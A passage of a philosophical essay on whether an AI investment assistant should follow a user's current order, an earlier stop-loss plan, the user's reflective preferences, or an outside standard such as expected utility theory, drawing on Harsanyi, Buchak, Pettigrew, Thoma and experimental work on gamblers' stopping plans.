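For Harsanyi, a person's risk attitude reflects how much the possible gains and losses matter to them, rather than a separate taste for risk. He imagines a man who pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000. Given those odds, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the price. Perhaps he badly needs a car, and $1,000 would cover the deposit. If Harsanyi is right, an assistant could ask the investor what the money is for and work out the investor's reflective risk attitude from the answer.

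If Buchak is right, two calm people can agree about what the money is for and still disagree about whether to take a risk. Suppose utility equals dollars and doubling brings an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000. Doubling is then worth −$500 to an investor with the risk function r(p) = p², but −1,000 + 0.707 × 2,000 = $414 to one with r(p) = √p. An investor can be calm, calculate correctly and still have the second attitude. Defenders can reply that the assistant only has to know what this particular user would choose. But the same user might lean towards different attitudes on two calm days, and Infante and colleagues' example of SuperReasoner, an imagined perfect reasoner, suggests that better reasoning need not remove this variation.

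An assistant can sometimes act without knowing exactly which risk attitude the user would reach on reflection. Let *a* be the weight the investor, when calm, gives to a 50% chance of doing better. Doubling is then worth −1,000 + 2,000*a* dollars, which is negative whenever *a* is below 0.5. If every attitude the investor might reach on reflection is at least slightly cautious, *a* is below 0.5 in each case, and selling is better than doubling under all of them.

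A better bet, with an even chance of winning $1,500 or losing $1,000, is worth −1,000 + 2,500*a* and becomes attractive once *a* passes 0.4. If the investor's calm attitude could fall anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, the bet is worth anything from −$125 to $125. The investor then has no reflective preference to follow, and the assistant needs some other reason to accept or decline, most obviously the investor's present choice.

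### Advice for the person who has to live with the risk

Even a well-chosen ideal self may want the wrong things for the actual person. The LessWrong writer crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the start time. A fully informed version of that person already knows it, so has no wish to look it up. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, which occurs when a theory defines something by what would happen under certain conditions, but those conditions would change the thing being defined.

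*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's theory as an attempt to escape the conditional fallacy. Railton calls the actual person A and the ideal version A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position, with A's body, habits and circumstances. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and how little Lonnie will enjoy clear fluids, but would still want him to drink them.

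The refinement matters for risk because the ideal self is calm and the user may not be. Suppose a riskier fund earns $500 more in an average year, but its swings would keep the user awake for forty nights. An ideal self choosing for itself would take the fund, because it would sleep soundly, but an ideal adviser has to count the user's sleepless nights. If the user would pay $20 to avoid each one, avoiding all forty is worth $800 to them, which is more than the fund's extra return. The adviser should also consider whether the user would hold the fund. If they would probably sell in the first bad month, they are unlikely to get the average return of someone who holds it for ten years. Harsanyi likewise tells us to judge a person's prospects in light of their own likely behaviour.

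In the opening case, the adviser would have to consider how miserable the investor will be if the assistant sells and the price then recovers. That misery is a reason not to sell, but it does not make a recovery more likely. A commenter called Eliezer (presumably Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment) makes a related distinction under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the LessWrong post with the film example. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want that future craving to count as a reason to give him heroin now. He wants his present values to judge what his future self would feel. In the same way, an adviser can take a user's fear into account without sharing it, though this doesn't settle how much money it is worth giving up to avoid a week of fear.

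### Objections to the ideal adviser

In the late 1980s and 1990s, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel attacked full-information theories. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls that they all doubted that anyone could have an accurate idea of what every option would be like. In his example, someone who has tried many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

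Rosati's version concerns whole lives. As Norlin explains it, fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of person from fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no settled personality from which to prefer either. The same might be true of a choice between a steady job and ten years of trading for a living. Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and then recover all the memories at once. But remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and crazy88 and a co-author report Sobel's further worry that the process might drive the adviser mad.

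The best reply is to require the adviser to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options, and that Rosati might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. The investor's calm self can compare gaining $1,000 with losing it without living through two lives. Crazy88 and the co-author add that an AI system needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good for someone, not a definition of the good that works in every case. The objection remains serious for decisions that would change the user, such as leaving a secure job to found a company.

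Sobel also argued that a person has a different ideal self at each moment, and that these selves may disagree. The investor's calm self at thirty may accept a risk that their calm self at sixty would refuse. Harsanyi counts only present informed preferences, which removes the disagreement but ignores the older self who may have to live on the savings. Crazy88 and the co-author favour a kind of parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which versions of the person from different times vote and bargain. A commenter asks why this should work within one person when a parliament of different people has not solved the problem of comparing their interests. For a single share trade, though, the calm selves of this week and next may well agree.

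What a person would want on reflection may also depend on the order in which they consider things. Railton suggests that we could work out what A+ would want by correcting A's beliefs a few at a time, but admits that this depends on a "big 'if'", namely that the order does not matter in the end. Velleman raised a similar problem for Brandt's test, since the same facts can be represented vividly in different ways, which may affect what a person wants. An investor who thinks first about retirement and then about the lost $1,000 may end up more cautious than one who starts with the loss. Railton would not mind if A+ found several options equally good, because a person's good can include more than one best option. An assistant can give the same answer as long as it acts only where different ways of reflecting lead to the same choice.

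Rosati also worried about estrangement. An adviser might have sympathies that the actual person lacks, so its advice might not appeal to them. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them loves it. Sobel answers that people are rarely so attached to their present wants. Travellers who ask locals where to eat, for example, do not feel threatened by the desires that the answer will give them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of the motivations that the theory idealises. An investor who wants to be daring would then have an adviser who takes that ideal seriously. Estrangement is also a smaller danger if the adviser differs from the user only in being well rested.

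David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more basic challenge. We put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Likewise, if people's wants determine what is good for them, there seems to be no reason to improve their wants. Sobel replies that a want based on a false picture of an option is not really a want for the option as it is. He compares improving wants to a careful ice-cream tasting, where the tasters cleanse their palates so that toothpaste does not spoil the first sample. The organisers can do this without knowing in advance which flavour each taster ought to prefer.

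Sobel's reply explains why an adviser needs accurate information, but it does not directly explain why the adviser must be calm. The investor may understand accurately what doubling involves and still want to do it. The feeling of loss might linger and distort how the next bet looks. That seems right for a user who wants to buy shares while in a bad mood after a quarrel. It is more doubtful for the investor, because recovering the loss may be what they want from the bet. On Sobel's account, then, calm matters only if emotion distorts the user's picture of the options, and we would need evidence that it does.

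### Reflective preferences in AI alignment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things an AI system might try to follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than making informed preferences the general answer.

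Yudkowsky took the idea furthest in 2004 with coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as roughly what people would want an AI to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It applies only to the extent that most people would then want the same things. He meant it for a superintelligence acting on behalf of humanity, which is a very different task from managing one person's savings.

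The idealised people know only what the AI knows, so risk remains wherever the AI is uncertain. The commenter Eliezer describes how a system might apply this to one person. It models how they decide, replaces their factual beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If somebody reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, the corrected model has them choose water. Suppose an investor with r(p) = p² wrongly believes that the share has a 75% chance of recovering. Doubling then looks worth −1,000 + 0.5625 × 2,000 = $125. At the assistant's figure of 50%, it is worth −$500, so the corrected investor sells.

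This procedure does not help if the investor has the odds right but measures gains and losses from $10,000. Eliezer argues that judging outcomes from a reference point leads to inconsistent choices, so a system should convert such judgements into judgements about the outcomes themselves. Doing so would remove one reason for the investor to double. But it assumes that the reference point is a mistake, which the critique of the inner rational agent gives reason to doubt. *On the limits of idealized values* questions whether an idealised self can be an authoritative standard at all. People can be wrong about how to get what they value, but sometimes they have to decide who to be, and an idealised self cannot settle that for them. The investor whose calm attitude lies anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45 may be in that position.

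*A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"* (Nagaraj, 2025) discusses a proposal for AI to prompt reflection, assist with it, and help people look back on past decisions. Nagaraj tested prompting in a small simulation in which AI agents chose between a practical car and a luxury one. One agent was designed to be likely to pick the luxury car against its own considered values. General advice about practicality before the choice did not correct this, but a reminder afterwards to consult its own values did. Nagaraj calls the simulation a "finger exercise", and the agent had definite values to return to, which a human investor may lack. Nagaraj also asks whether the endorsement that counts is the one people give straight after reflecting or the one they give years later, when experience may have changed their minds.

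In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form preferences partly through interacting with AI systems, and that asking about a preference can itself change it. One assistant might ask the upset investor how they would feel after losing another $1,000. Another might ask how they would feel if they sold and the price recovered. Both questions are fair, but the first may lead the investor to sell and the second to hold on. Kanwal and Tran want developers to limit this influence and make sure people endorse, on reflection, how their preferences change. But the assistant may shape that endorsement too. Asking both questions would reduce this influence, as would showing the user arguments against the assistant's suggestion, which Nagaraj recommends. A plan the investor wrote down before consulting any assistant is at least free of it.

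## The case for holding to a plan the user made in advance

Another advantage of following the investor's plan to sell at 10% down is that the investor actually decided on it. The assistant has a real instruction, so it doesn't need to work out what a calm, well-informed version of the user would choose. But it also has a newer instruction, so anyone who defends the plan must explain why the older of two real decisions should take priority.

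One explanation is that the plan was part of the decision to take the risk. Perhaps the investor would never have put $10,000 into one company without a plan to sell if the investment fell to $9,000. Cancelling the sale would then leave them with a risk they would have turned down at the start. Another explanation is that people want plans they can rely on. If an assistant drops a plan as soon as the user objects, the plan is useless to someone who made it because they expected to object.

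### Tied to the mast

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster uses Homer's Ulysses as his standard example of a person who binds himself in advance. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. For Elster, people bind themselves when they change something outside their own heads now to make it more likely that they will act as planned later. A standing order to an assistant to sell meets this definition, but a private resolution to sell does not. The order puts the assistant in the position of the crew, who were told in advance not to give in to Ulysses' later pleas.

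Psychiatry has a form of advance plan called the Ulysses contract. While well, a person with bipolar disorder signs a document asking clinicians to treat them when certain signs of mania appear, even if they refuse at the time. Someone who has been through several episodes may know how they begin and the harm they do. Critics object that clinicians end up forcing treatment on a patient who may still be able to decide. Many proposals therefore let the contract take effect only once a clinician finds that the patient has lost the capacity to make the decision.

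The investor's sell order has none of these features. It doesn't say what the assistant should do if the investor objects, it isn't based on an earlier episode, and the investor, though upset, can understand the trade. An ordinary stop order is an instruction, which people can normally withdraw. The investor could have turned it into something like a Ulysses contract by adding that the assistant should sell even if told not to. The assistant's authority to refuse the later order would then have come from the investor rather than from a theory about which of the investor's preferences is the true one.

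### Resolute choice

Can a person have reason to keep to a plan when nothing outside them enforces it? *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) sets out the options for someone who expects to be tempted. In its example, a man wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that he will later wish he had left after five. An investor who expects to be upset by a fall in the share price is in the same position. Their first choice is to buy the share and sell if it falls 10%, their second is not to buy, and their last is to buy and then double the stake after a fall.

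A "sophisticated" chooser predicts the doubling and so does not buy. A chooser who can bind themselves buys with an irrevocable limit and pays whatever the binding costs. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, which means adopting the plan that looks best at the outset and carrying it out, even if one would choose differently when facing the later decision afresh. The resolute investor gets the best of the three outcomes, because they buy and keep to the limit without paying to bind themselves.

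McClennen argues on practical grounds that people who can keep to their plans do better than people who can't, by the standards they had when they made the plans. In cases of temptation, they also do better by the standards they return to afterwards. If the investor has calmed down by next week, they will favour the sale again, as they did last month.

Pettigrew objects that resolute choice seems to forbid acting on any new preference. Once a plan for your whole life was available, you would have to adopt it and follow it to the end, and he sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip. This objection is serious for resolute choice as a general rule of rationality, but less so for a plan that covers a single trade and conflicts with a mood that will probably pass. Pettigrew notes that we are more inclined to side with the earlier preference when the change is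 brief and lasts only as long as the situation that caused it, as when people become willing to lose far more money once they sit down at a poker table.

McClennen's resolute choice is also advice to the investor, and it does not imply that anyone else, including an assistant, should hold the investor to the plan. Thoma's doubt about whether the pressure to stick to one's own resolutions extends to other people applies here too.

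### Whether an earlier self has authority over a later one

A promise to a friend binds you until the friend releases you, but you can release yourself from a promise to yourself whenever you want, so it is unclear how such a promise binds you at all. One way to give it force is to treat your earlier and later selves as something like different people, but this also weakens the earlier self's claim to be in charge.

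Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. Where the connections are weak, we may regard the later self as distinct from the one who made a commitment, and the commitment binds less. That matters a great deal for a plan made at thirty about savings at sixty, but little for the share, because the investor who wants to double has nearly all the memories, projects and character of the one who placed the sell order a month ago.

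In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group of selves with different values, each of which decides by a weighted average of the group's utilities. The decision can depend on the weights. Suppose today's investor prefers doubling to selling by 5 units, while last month's and next week's each prefer selling by 3. With equal weights, the average is (5 − 3 − 3) ÷ 3 = −0.33, so the investor should sell. If today's self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the average is 2.5 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 1, so the investor should double. Pettigrew would give more weight to selves whose values are close to the present ones, and some to past selves whose sacrifices benefit us now, but neither idea determines the investor's exact weights. He also leaves the question of sensitivity to risk for later work.

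His examples show that it matters a great deal whether the change lasts. Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician but no longer cares about it and now wants to study physics. Few people would hold her to the old ambition. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to charity, but he expects that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If he signs, he overrules a settled and foreseeable change of values rather than a passing urge. An assistant that enforced every earlier decision would treat Blandine, Fernando and the upset investor alike.

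Writers on medical ethics have faced the same issue with patients who have lost much of their mental capacity. *Remaining True to Ourselves* describes the view that if a person can still value or care about things, their present perspective has a standing that makes it wrong to appeal to their former values. On that view, the investor's order clearly overrides the plan. The article denies that either the past or the present perspective has exclusive authority, and holds that past values can sometimes bear on a person's present interests. That makes the plan relevant to what the assistant should do, but not decisive.

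### Why plans and later choices differ

A calculation shows that a user's order can conflict with their earlier plan even if their attitude to risk stays the same. Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that something in the user changes between the two. Suppose a gambler may take up to three even bets of 1 and is choosing between a plan to stop at the first loss and a plan to stop at the first gain.

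| Final result | Chance if stopping at the first loss | Chance if stopping at the first gain |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| +1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| −3 | 0 | 1/8 |

The two plans are mirror images and both average zero, but only the plan to stop at the first loss offers a small chance of a large win.

*A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012), by the economist Nicholas Barberis, uses prospect theory to explain why people might plan to stop after losses and then do the opposite. In the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight, which makes the 1-in-8 chance of winning 3 units attractive in advance. Once they are ahead or behind, the shape of the value curve matters more, so people who are ahead want to stop and people who are behind want to go on.

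Take a gambler who values a gain of x at x^0.88 and counts losses 1.5 times as heavily. As in Buchak's theory, the weights apply to the chance of doing at least so well or, for losses, at least so badly. Under a standard formula with strong overweighting, a chance of 1/8 gets a weight of 0.213, a chance of 1/4 gets 0.268 and a chance of 1/2 gets 0.354. A single even bet is worth 0.354 − 1.5 × 0.354 = −0.177, so the gambler would refuse it. The plan to stop at the first loss is worth

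0.213 × 2.63 + (0.268 − 0.213) × 1 − 1.5 × 0.354 × 1 = 0.084

where 2.63 is the value of winning 3. That is slightly better than not playing, so the gambler starts.

If the first bet wins, stopping is worth 1. Keeping to the plan is worth 0.268 × 2.63 + (0.354 − 0.268) × 1 = 0.791, so the gambler stops. The chance of finishing with 3 has doubled from 1/8 to 1/4, but its weight has risen by only about a quarter. If the first bet loses, stopping is worth −1.5. One more bet leads to either 0 or −2 and is worth −1.5 × 0.354 × 1.84 = −0.977, so the gambler bets again. They stop if that bet brings them back to zero and bet a third time if it loses.

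These choices produce the same results as stopping at the first gain. At the start, the gambler would have valued that plan at −0.57 and refused it. Their value curve and weights never changed, so an assistant could know their risk attitude perfectly and still face a conflict between their original plan and their later order.

Prospect theory does not predict this pattern for everyone. Ebert and Voigt (2023) report in *Eliciting Stopping Times* that Barberis tried 8,000 combinations of curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion for a game of up to five bets, and that the gambler would start playing in 1,813 of them. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) extends the model and finds that gamblers who start without foreseeing their own change of mind always end up stopping after gains and continuing after losses.

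### What traders and experimental subjects did

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, looked for this reversal in a large online broker's records and in a series of experiments. In the 2023 working paper of the same title, they describe 187,521 traders from more than 150 countries, who mostly traded currency contracts with borrowed money. The broker required traders to set a limit for gains and a limit for losses whenever they opened a position. The position closed automatically if the price reached either limit, but until then traders could move the limits or close the position themselves.

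Of the traders, 46% usually planned to leave after a smaller loss than gain, 32% usually planned the opposite, and 22% set the two limits at equal distances, which was the broker's default. Traders most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a gaining position by closing it before it reached the gain limit. With borrowing taken into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points further away than its loss limit, but by closing, the loss limit was 5.46 points further away than the gain limit.

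News might explain some of these changes, but probably not most of them, because the median position lasted only 3.6 hours. The records don't include what the traders believed about future prices, so Heimer and colleagues ran experiments, with 2,621 participants in all, in which everyone knew the odds. In the main experiment, 295 people could bet 50 cents at a time, with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it. Some could bet only once, while others could bet up to 26 times and decided after each result whether to continue. A separate group could also bet up to 26 times, but first had to set binding limits on their total gain and loss.

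Of the people with binding limits who chose to bet, 84% had set a tighter limit on losses than on gains, and 7% had done the reverse. On average, they would stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. But among people who decided as they went along, those who had lost their first bet were 19 to 27 percentage points more likely to still be betting over the next few rounds than those who had won it. The plans would have led to a loss 49% of the time and a gain 40% of the time, with an occasional large win to compensate. In practice, people without binding limits finished with a loss 36% of the time and a gain 48% of the time, but their losses were larger.

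Binding limits also made people more willing to start. About 95% of those who had them took the first bet, compared with 82% of those who decided as they went. This counts against Sugden's view that people with inconsistent preferences rarely want to be bound. The evidence is indirect, because nobody chose between a binding and a non-binding version, but Heimer and colleagues tested some other explanations. Telling people that no choice of limits could change the average return did not change how many started, and participants found the binding version, if anything, more complicated.

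Ebert and Voigt found that people kept to their plans much more closely. Each of their 400 participants planned when to stop in a series of up to five even bets of 25 pence, marking the stopping points on a diagram of every possible running total. They then played ten times with the plan on the screen as the default, and followed it in about 86% of their decisions. The departures were in the direction Barberis predicts, but they were small.

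Part of the difference may lie in how freely people could plan. Heimer and colleagues allowed only one fixed limit on each side, and as Ebert and Voigt point out, people who abandon a plan that never quite matched what they wanted are not necessarily inconsistent. Many of Ebert and Voigt's participants chose a stopping point that rose as they won. An investor with a similar plan might sell if the share falls 10% below its highest price so far, which would mean selling at $10,800 after a rise to $12,000. An assistant can easily carry out such instructions, and inviting users to give them might prevent some conflicts between plans and orders. But the participants, unlike the traders, were also playing for small sums with their own plan in front of them. And 100 of the 400 planned to stay in longer after losses than after gains, so an assistant should not assume that every plan is meant to cut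 losses.

### Whether the plan measures what is good for the user

Departures from a plan do not show that the plan was better. Heimer and colleagues accept this, since in their account probability weighting shapes both the plans and the departures. To decide between the two, they used a method from Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky, in which researchers describe the same options differently and see which choices people still make.

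In this study, 160 people made the first bet and saw the result. Heimer and colleagues then asked them for the most they would be willing to lose and to gain in total, counting what they had already won or lost. They had the same options as people deciding round by round, since they could stop at once by naming the amount they had already lost. People again set tighter limits on losses than on gains, with the average gain limit nearly three times the average loss limit. The limits did not differ significantly between those who had just lost and those who had just won. Heimer and colleagues conclude that the plan is the better measure of welfare, because people returned to it even in the middle of the game when the question drew their attention to final outcomes.

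This is the best available evidence for treating the plan as authoritative, but it is weaker than it looks. The new question closely resembles the one people answer when they make a plan. People asked for a maximum loss and a maximum gain may name a small loss and a large gain whenever they are asked, so the agreement may be due to the wording. The study also assumes that people should focus on final outcomes. Someone who cares about not ending with a loss could reply that the round-by-round version shows what matters to them, which the other version hides. The study found no significant difference between winners and losers, but with 160 people, that is not strong evidence that there is none.

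In simulations by Heimer and colleagues, people who foresee their own inconsistency would pay up to 166% of a single stake, or 83 cents, for a way to enforce the plan. But these figures assume that prospect theory measures what is good for a person, including the inflated weight it gives to small chances. If the gambler in the three-bet example gave the probabilities their true weight, the plan would be worth 0.125 × 2.63 + 0.125 × 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.30, and they would not play. Harsanyi's calm and careful reasoner might therefore reject both the plan and the departure from it. The study gives an assistant some reason to prefer the investor's plan to the investor's order, but it doesn't show that the investor would want the plan on reflection.

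### Limits that the user can move

In practice, most limits can be changed. In a further experiment by Heimer and colleagues, 149 people set limits before learning whether the limits would be binding, then decided whether to start betting. Those with non-binding limits were as willing to start as those with binding ones, yet 80.7% of those who reached a limit they could override kept betting. Because the same people made the plan and the later choice, this result also shows individuals breaking their own plans, which the main experiment could not show.

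A limit that does not hold can be worse than no limit. The gambler in the three-bet example starts to play because they value the plan at 0.084, but what they will actually do is worth −0.57 by the same measure. Had they foreseen their behaviour and not counted on a limit to change it, they would have stayed out, which is worth 0. Heimer and colleagues call this the "illusion of commitment". They suggest it may undermine a European rule under which investment firms must tell clients when a portfolio has fallen 10% since the start of the quarter. Clients may take on more risk because they expect to act on the warning, and then ignore it. This is a prediction, and Heimer and colleagues did not test the rule itself.

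It also matters whether a plan takes effect by default or only if the user acts. Urs Fischbacher, Gerson Hoffmann and Simeon Schudy compared the two in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (2016), a laboratory experiment with 72 participants. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning shares more readily than losing ones. Some investors had their shares sold automatically when the price reached a limit they had set. Others set the same kind of limits but received only a reminder and still had to decide whether to sell. Automatic selling significantly increased how often people sold at a loss, while the reminder had no effect. The automatic sales were not binding, since people could change their limits in any round or buy the share back at the same price.

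This would favour an assistant that sells at $9,000 and tells the investor afterwards over one that asks first. But the broker's limits were also automatic, and traders moved them so they wouldn't trigger while the price was still falling. A default may not be enough when investors have real money at stake and time to watch the loss grow.

Other kinds of commitment give mixed results. *Soft Commitments, Reminders, and Academic Performance* reports a field experiment in which students offered a non-binding agreement to stay on track for graduation were more likely to sit and pass their exams, whereas reminders alone had no effect. An investor can break a plan with one message, though, while breaking that agreement takes months of neglect. Penalties can also fail. In John (2018), *When Commitment Fails*, low-income bank customers designed their own savings plans and chose the penalties for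 missing payments. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to change their behaviour.

When a user makes a plan, the assistant should tell them whether it will let them abandon it later, so that the plan doesn't falsely reassure them. An investor may buy a share only because they think a stop order will limit their loss to $1,000. If the assistant will cancel that order on request, the investor needs to know this before buying.

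## The case for a standard that does not come from the user

The investor's order, plan and reflective preference all come from the investor, and there are good objections to following each of them. A developer could avoid choosing among them by giving the assistant a standard from elsewhere, such as decision theory, a moral rule about taking risks for other people, or the norms of a profession like financial advice. Under such a standard, the assistant can still consider what the user wants, but someone else decides how much that counts.

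### Correcting choices towards expected utility

The most precise proposal is the debiasing method already mentioned, which removes loss aversion and probability weighting from a person's choices. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed it for cases in which nobody can talk through the person's inconsistent answers with them.

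A person who weighs losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains would refuse a coin flip to win $150 or lose $100. An assistant using the method would weigh losses and gains equally, value the flip at 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25, and advise the person to accept. Keeping a curved utility function barely changes the value at these stakes. For someone with $100,000 and a square-root utility function over total wealth, the flip is worth $24.96.

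Removing probability weighting can matter just as much. Suppose the same person has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and treats it as a 4% chance. They might pay up to $400 for insurance. Using the true probability and the square-root curve, the assistant would value that insurance at only about $103 and advise against a policy that costs $150.

These large corrections are typical of small and medium stakes. Sugden points out that when gains and losses are modest, prospect theory attributes nearly all risk aversion to loss aversion, probability weighting and people's declining sensitivity as gains and losses grow. If we treat all of these as biases and correct for them, very little of a person's caution remains.

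Why would anyone want an assistant to do this? Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, sets out the best case before rejecting it:

1. Expected utility theory is the correct account of rational choice under risk.
2. The utility curve in prospect theory measures how much a person values each outcome, and so captures their ends.
3. The rational way to pursue those ends is to maximise the average of that utility, using the true probabilities.
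4. Correcting someone's choice of means is much less objectionable than replacing their ends.

The fourth step is somewhat persuasive. If Ron's goal is to recover from pneumonia, a doctor who steers him to the right medication hasn't imposed a view of the good life on him. People are also more likely to be wrong about means than about what they ultimately want. Unlike other attempts to correct inconsistent choices, the method also gives a definite answer about which choice to change.

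Small refusals also add up. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of retirement savers, who would very probably end up with much less money if they always chose the safe investment. An assistant may make hundreds of small decisions for a user. A hundred of these coin flips would win $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of an overall loss. However, this is a reason to consider the flips together rather than to remove loss aversion. Even if losses count 1.955 times as much as gains, the hundred flips together are worth nearly $2,500 to the person who refuses each one separately. An assistant could point this out without trying to change the user's dislike of losses.

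### Whether the corrected choice still serves the user's goals

Thoma grants that expected utility theory is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but still thinks the argument fails. One problem is that the utility curve may leave out some of what a person cares about. Two people could make exactly the same choices even though one cares only about money and the other also cares about the chance of getting through the day without a loss. Under the method, both get the same curve and the same λ, and therefore the same advice to accept the coin flip. That advice may be good for the first person, but it ignores one of the second person's goals.

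The same doubt applies to λ, which might reflect a real concern about losses or the way someone presented the choice. Thoma notes that Bleichrodt and colleagues accept this distinction and want to correct only the loss aversion that comes from irrelevant presentation. But choices alone may not show which kind of loss aversion a person has. An assistant can ask, which a government planning for millions of people usually cannot. But if it can ask about the user's goals, it can also ask whether they want the bet, which leaves less need for the method.

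The curve may also mix how much someone values each outcome with how willing they are to take chances. A few studies provide some evidence against this worry. In them, the utilities estimated with prospect theory matched people's judgements of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another when no risk was involved. Thoma considers this evidence too limited to rely on, since one of the main studies used only gambles with two possible gains. Because no one in that study could lose money, its results provide little evidence about a user who is facing a loss.

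Thoma's other objection would apply even if the curve measured the user's goals perfectly. Cookie Monster values every cookie equally, however many he has eaten. He takes 47 cookies for certain over a coin flip between 100 and none. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies the same way but takes the flip, because it averages 50. Neither seems irrational. Both can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory if the utility function describing Cookie Monster's choices reflects his caution as well as how much he values cookies.

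The debiasing method would make Cookie Monster choose as his cousin does. It takes a measure of how much he values cookies and maximises its average, which in effect requires him to be risk-neutral about what he values. Expected utility theory doesn't require that. Thoma compares this to forcing someone to take the right-hand road when the left-hand one leads to the same place equally well. The interference respects the traveller's goal but doesn't help them reach it.

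A defender can reply that the people who need debiasing are inconsistent, unlike Cookie Monster. Thoma agrees that these people are making some kind of mistake. But the method treats loss aversion and probability weighting as entirely mistaken, as if everyone were trying to be risk-neutral and failing. If people corrected their own choices to fit expected utility theory, at least some of them would probably stay cautious.

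Thoma therefore prefers to use the expected-utility model closest to the person's actual choices. For someone who values each extra dollar equally but is very cautious about gambles, debiasing would replace the caution with risk neutrality, while the closest model would keep much of it.

This is more respectful, but it runs into the problem that Rabin identified. Suppose we model the person as equally cautious at every level of wealth, with a utility curve that makes them just willing to take a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $195.50. The model then fits their refusal of the $150 flip, but it also implies that they would refuse any coin flip that could lose more than $147, even if the prize were a million dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious. A model that also fits the person's choices about large sums would need a much straighter curve, which might imply that they should accept the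 $150 flip after all. So how far Thoma's alternative protects a user's caution over small sums depends on which of their choices the assistant tries to fit.

Sugden interprets Bleichrodt and colleagues' method without claiming that it reveals people's true preferences. In this interpretation, which he calls regularisation, a decision-maker converts someone's inconsistent choices into a consistent ranking because the decision-maker needs one, without having to say that the person made a mistake. Sugden himself favours judging by opportunity, but he finds regularisation defensible and suggests that it could suit a financial adviser whose client has handed over a complicated decision. The adviser might use a questionnaire to learn the client's attitude to risk and then fit an expected-utility model to the answers. The client could reasonably expect the adviser to be consistent without having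 any particular model in mind.

An assistant that chooses funds at a user's request is in a similar position. An assistant ordered to make a particular trade is not, because the investor hasn't handed that decision over. The method would also give the assistant little reason to resist the order. With λ set to 1, an investor with $100,000 in total and a square-root utility curve is nearly indifferent to an even bet of $1,000, so doubling the holding is worse than selling by the equivalent of about $2.50.

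### Caution when the user's attitude is unknown

Buchak rejects the idea that everyone should be risk-neutral, so her standard for choosing on someone else's behalf is a moral one. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder. The cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you don't know how he feels about risk. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would slightly ease a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm, leaving him in moderate pain. Buchak thinks you may choose either treatment for your own shoulder but should choose ice for his.

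We can put numbers on the case. Let relief be worth 12, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. Heat then averages 6 and ice averages 5, so a risk-neutral person would choose heat. Under the cautious risk function r(p) = p², heat is worth 0.25 × 12 = 3 and ice is worth 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.5. The caution has limits, because heat becomes the better choice under this function once the chance of a spasm passes 60%. (For a risk-neutral person the threshold is about 43%.)

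Buchak's general rule is to use the person's own risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise to use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Someone who never leaves the house for fear of a car accident is too cautious to set the standard. The argument for the rule runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone ends up worse off than they would have been under another choice, whoever made the choice owes them a justification.
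2. The worse the result is compared with the other possible results, the stronger the justification has to be.
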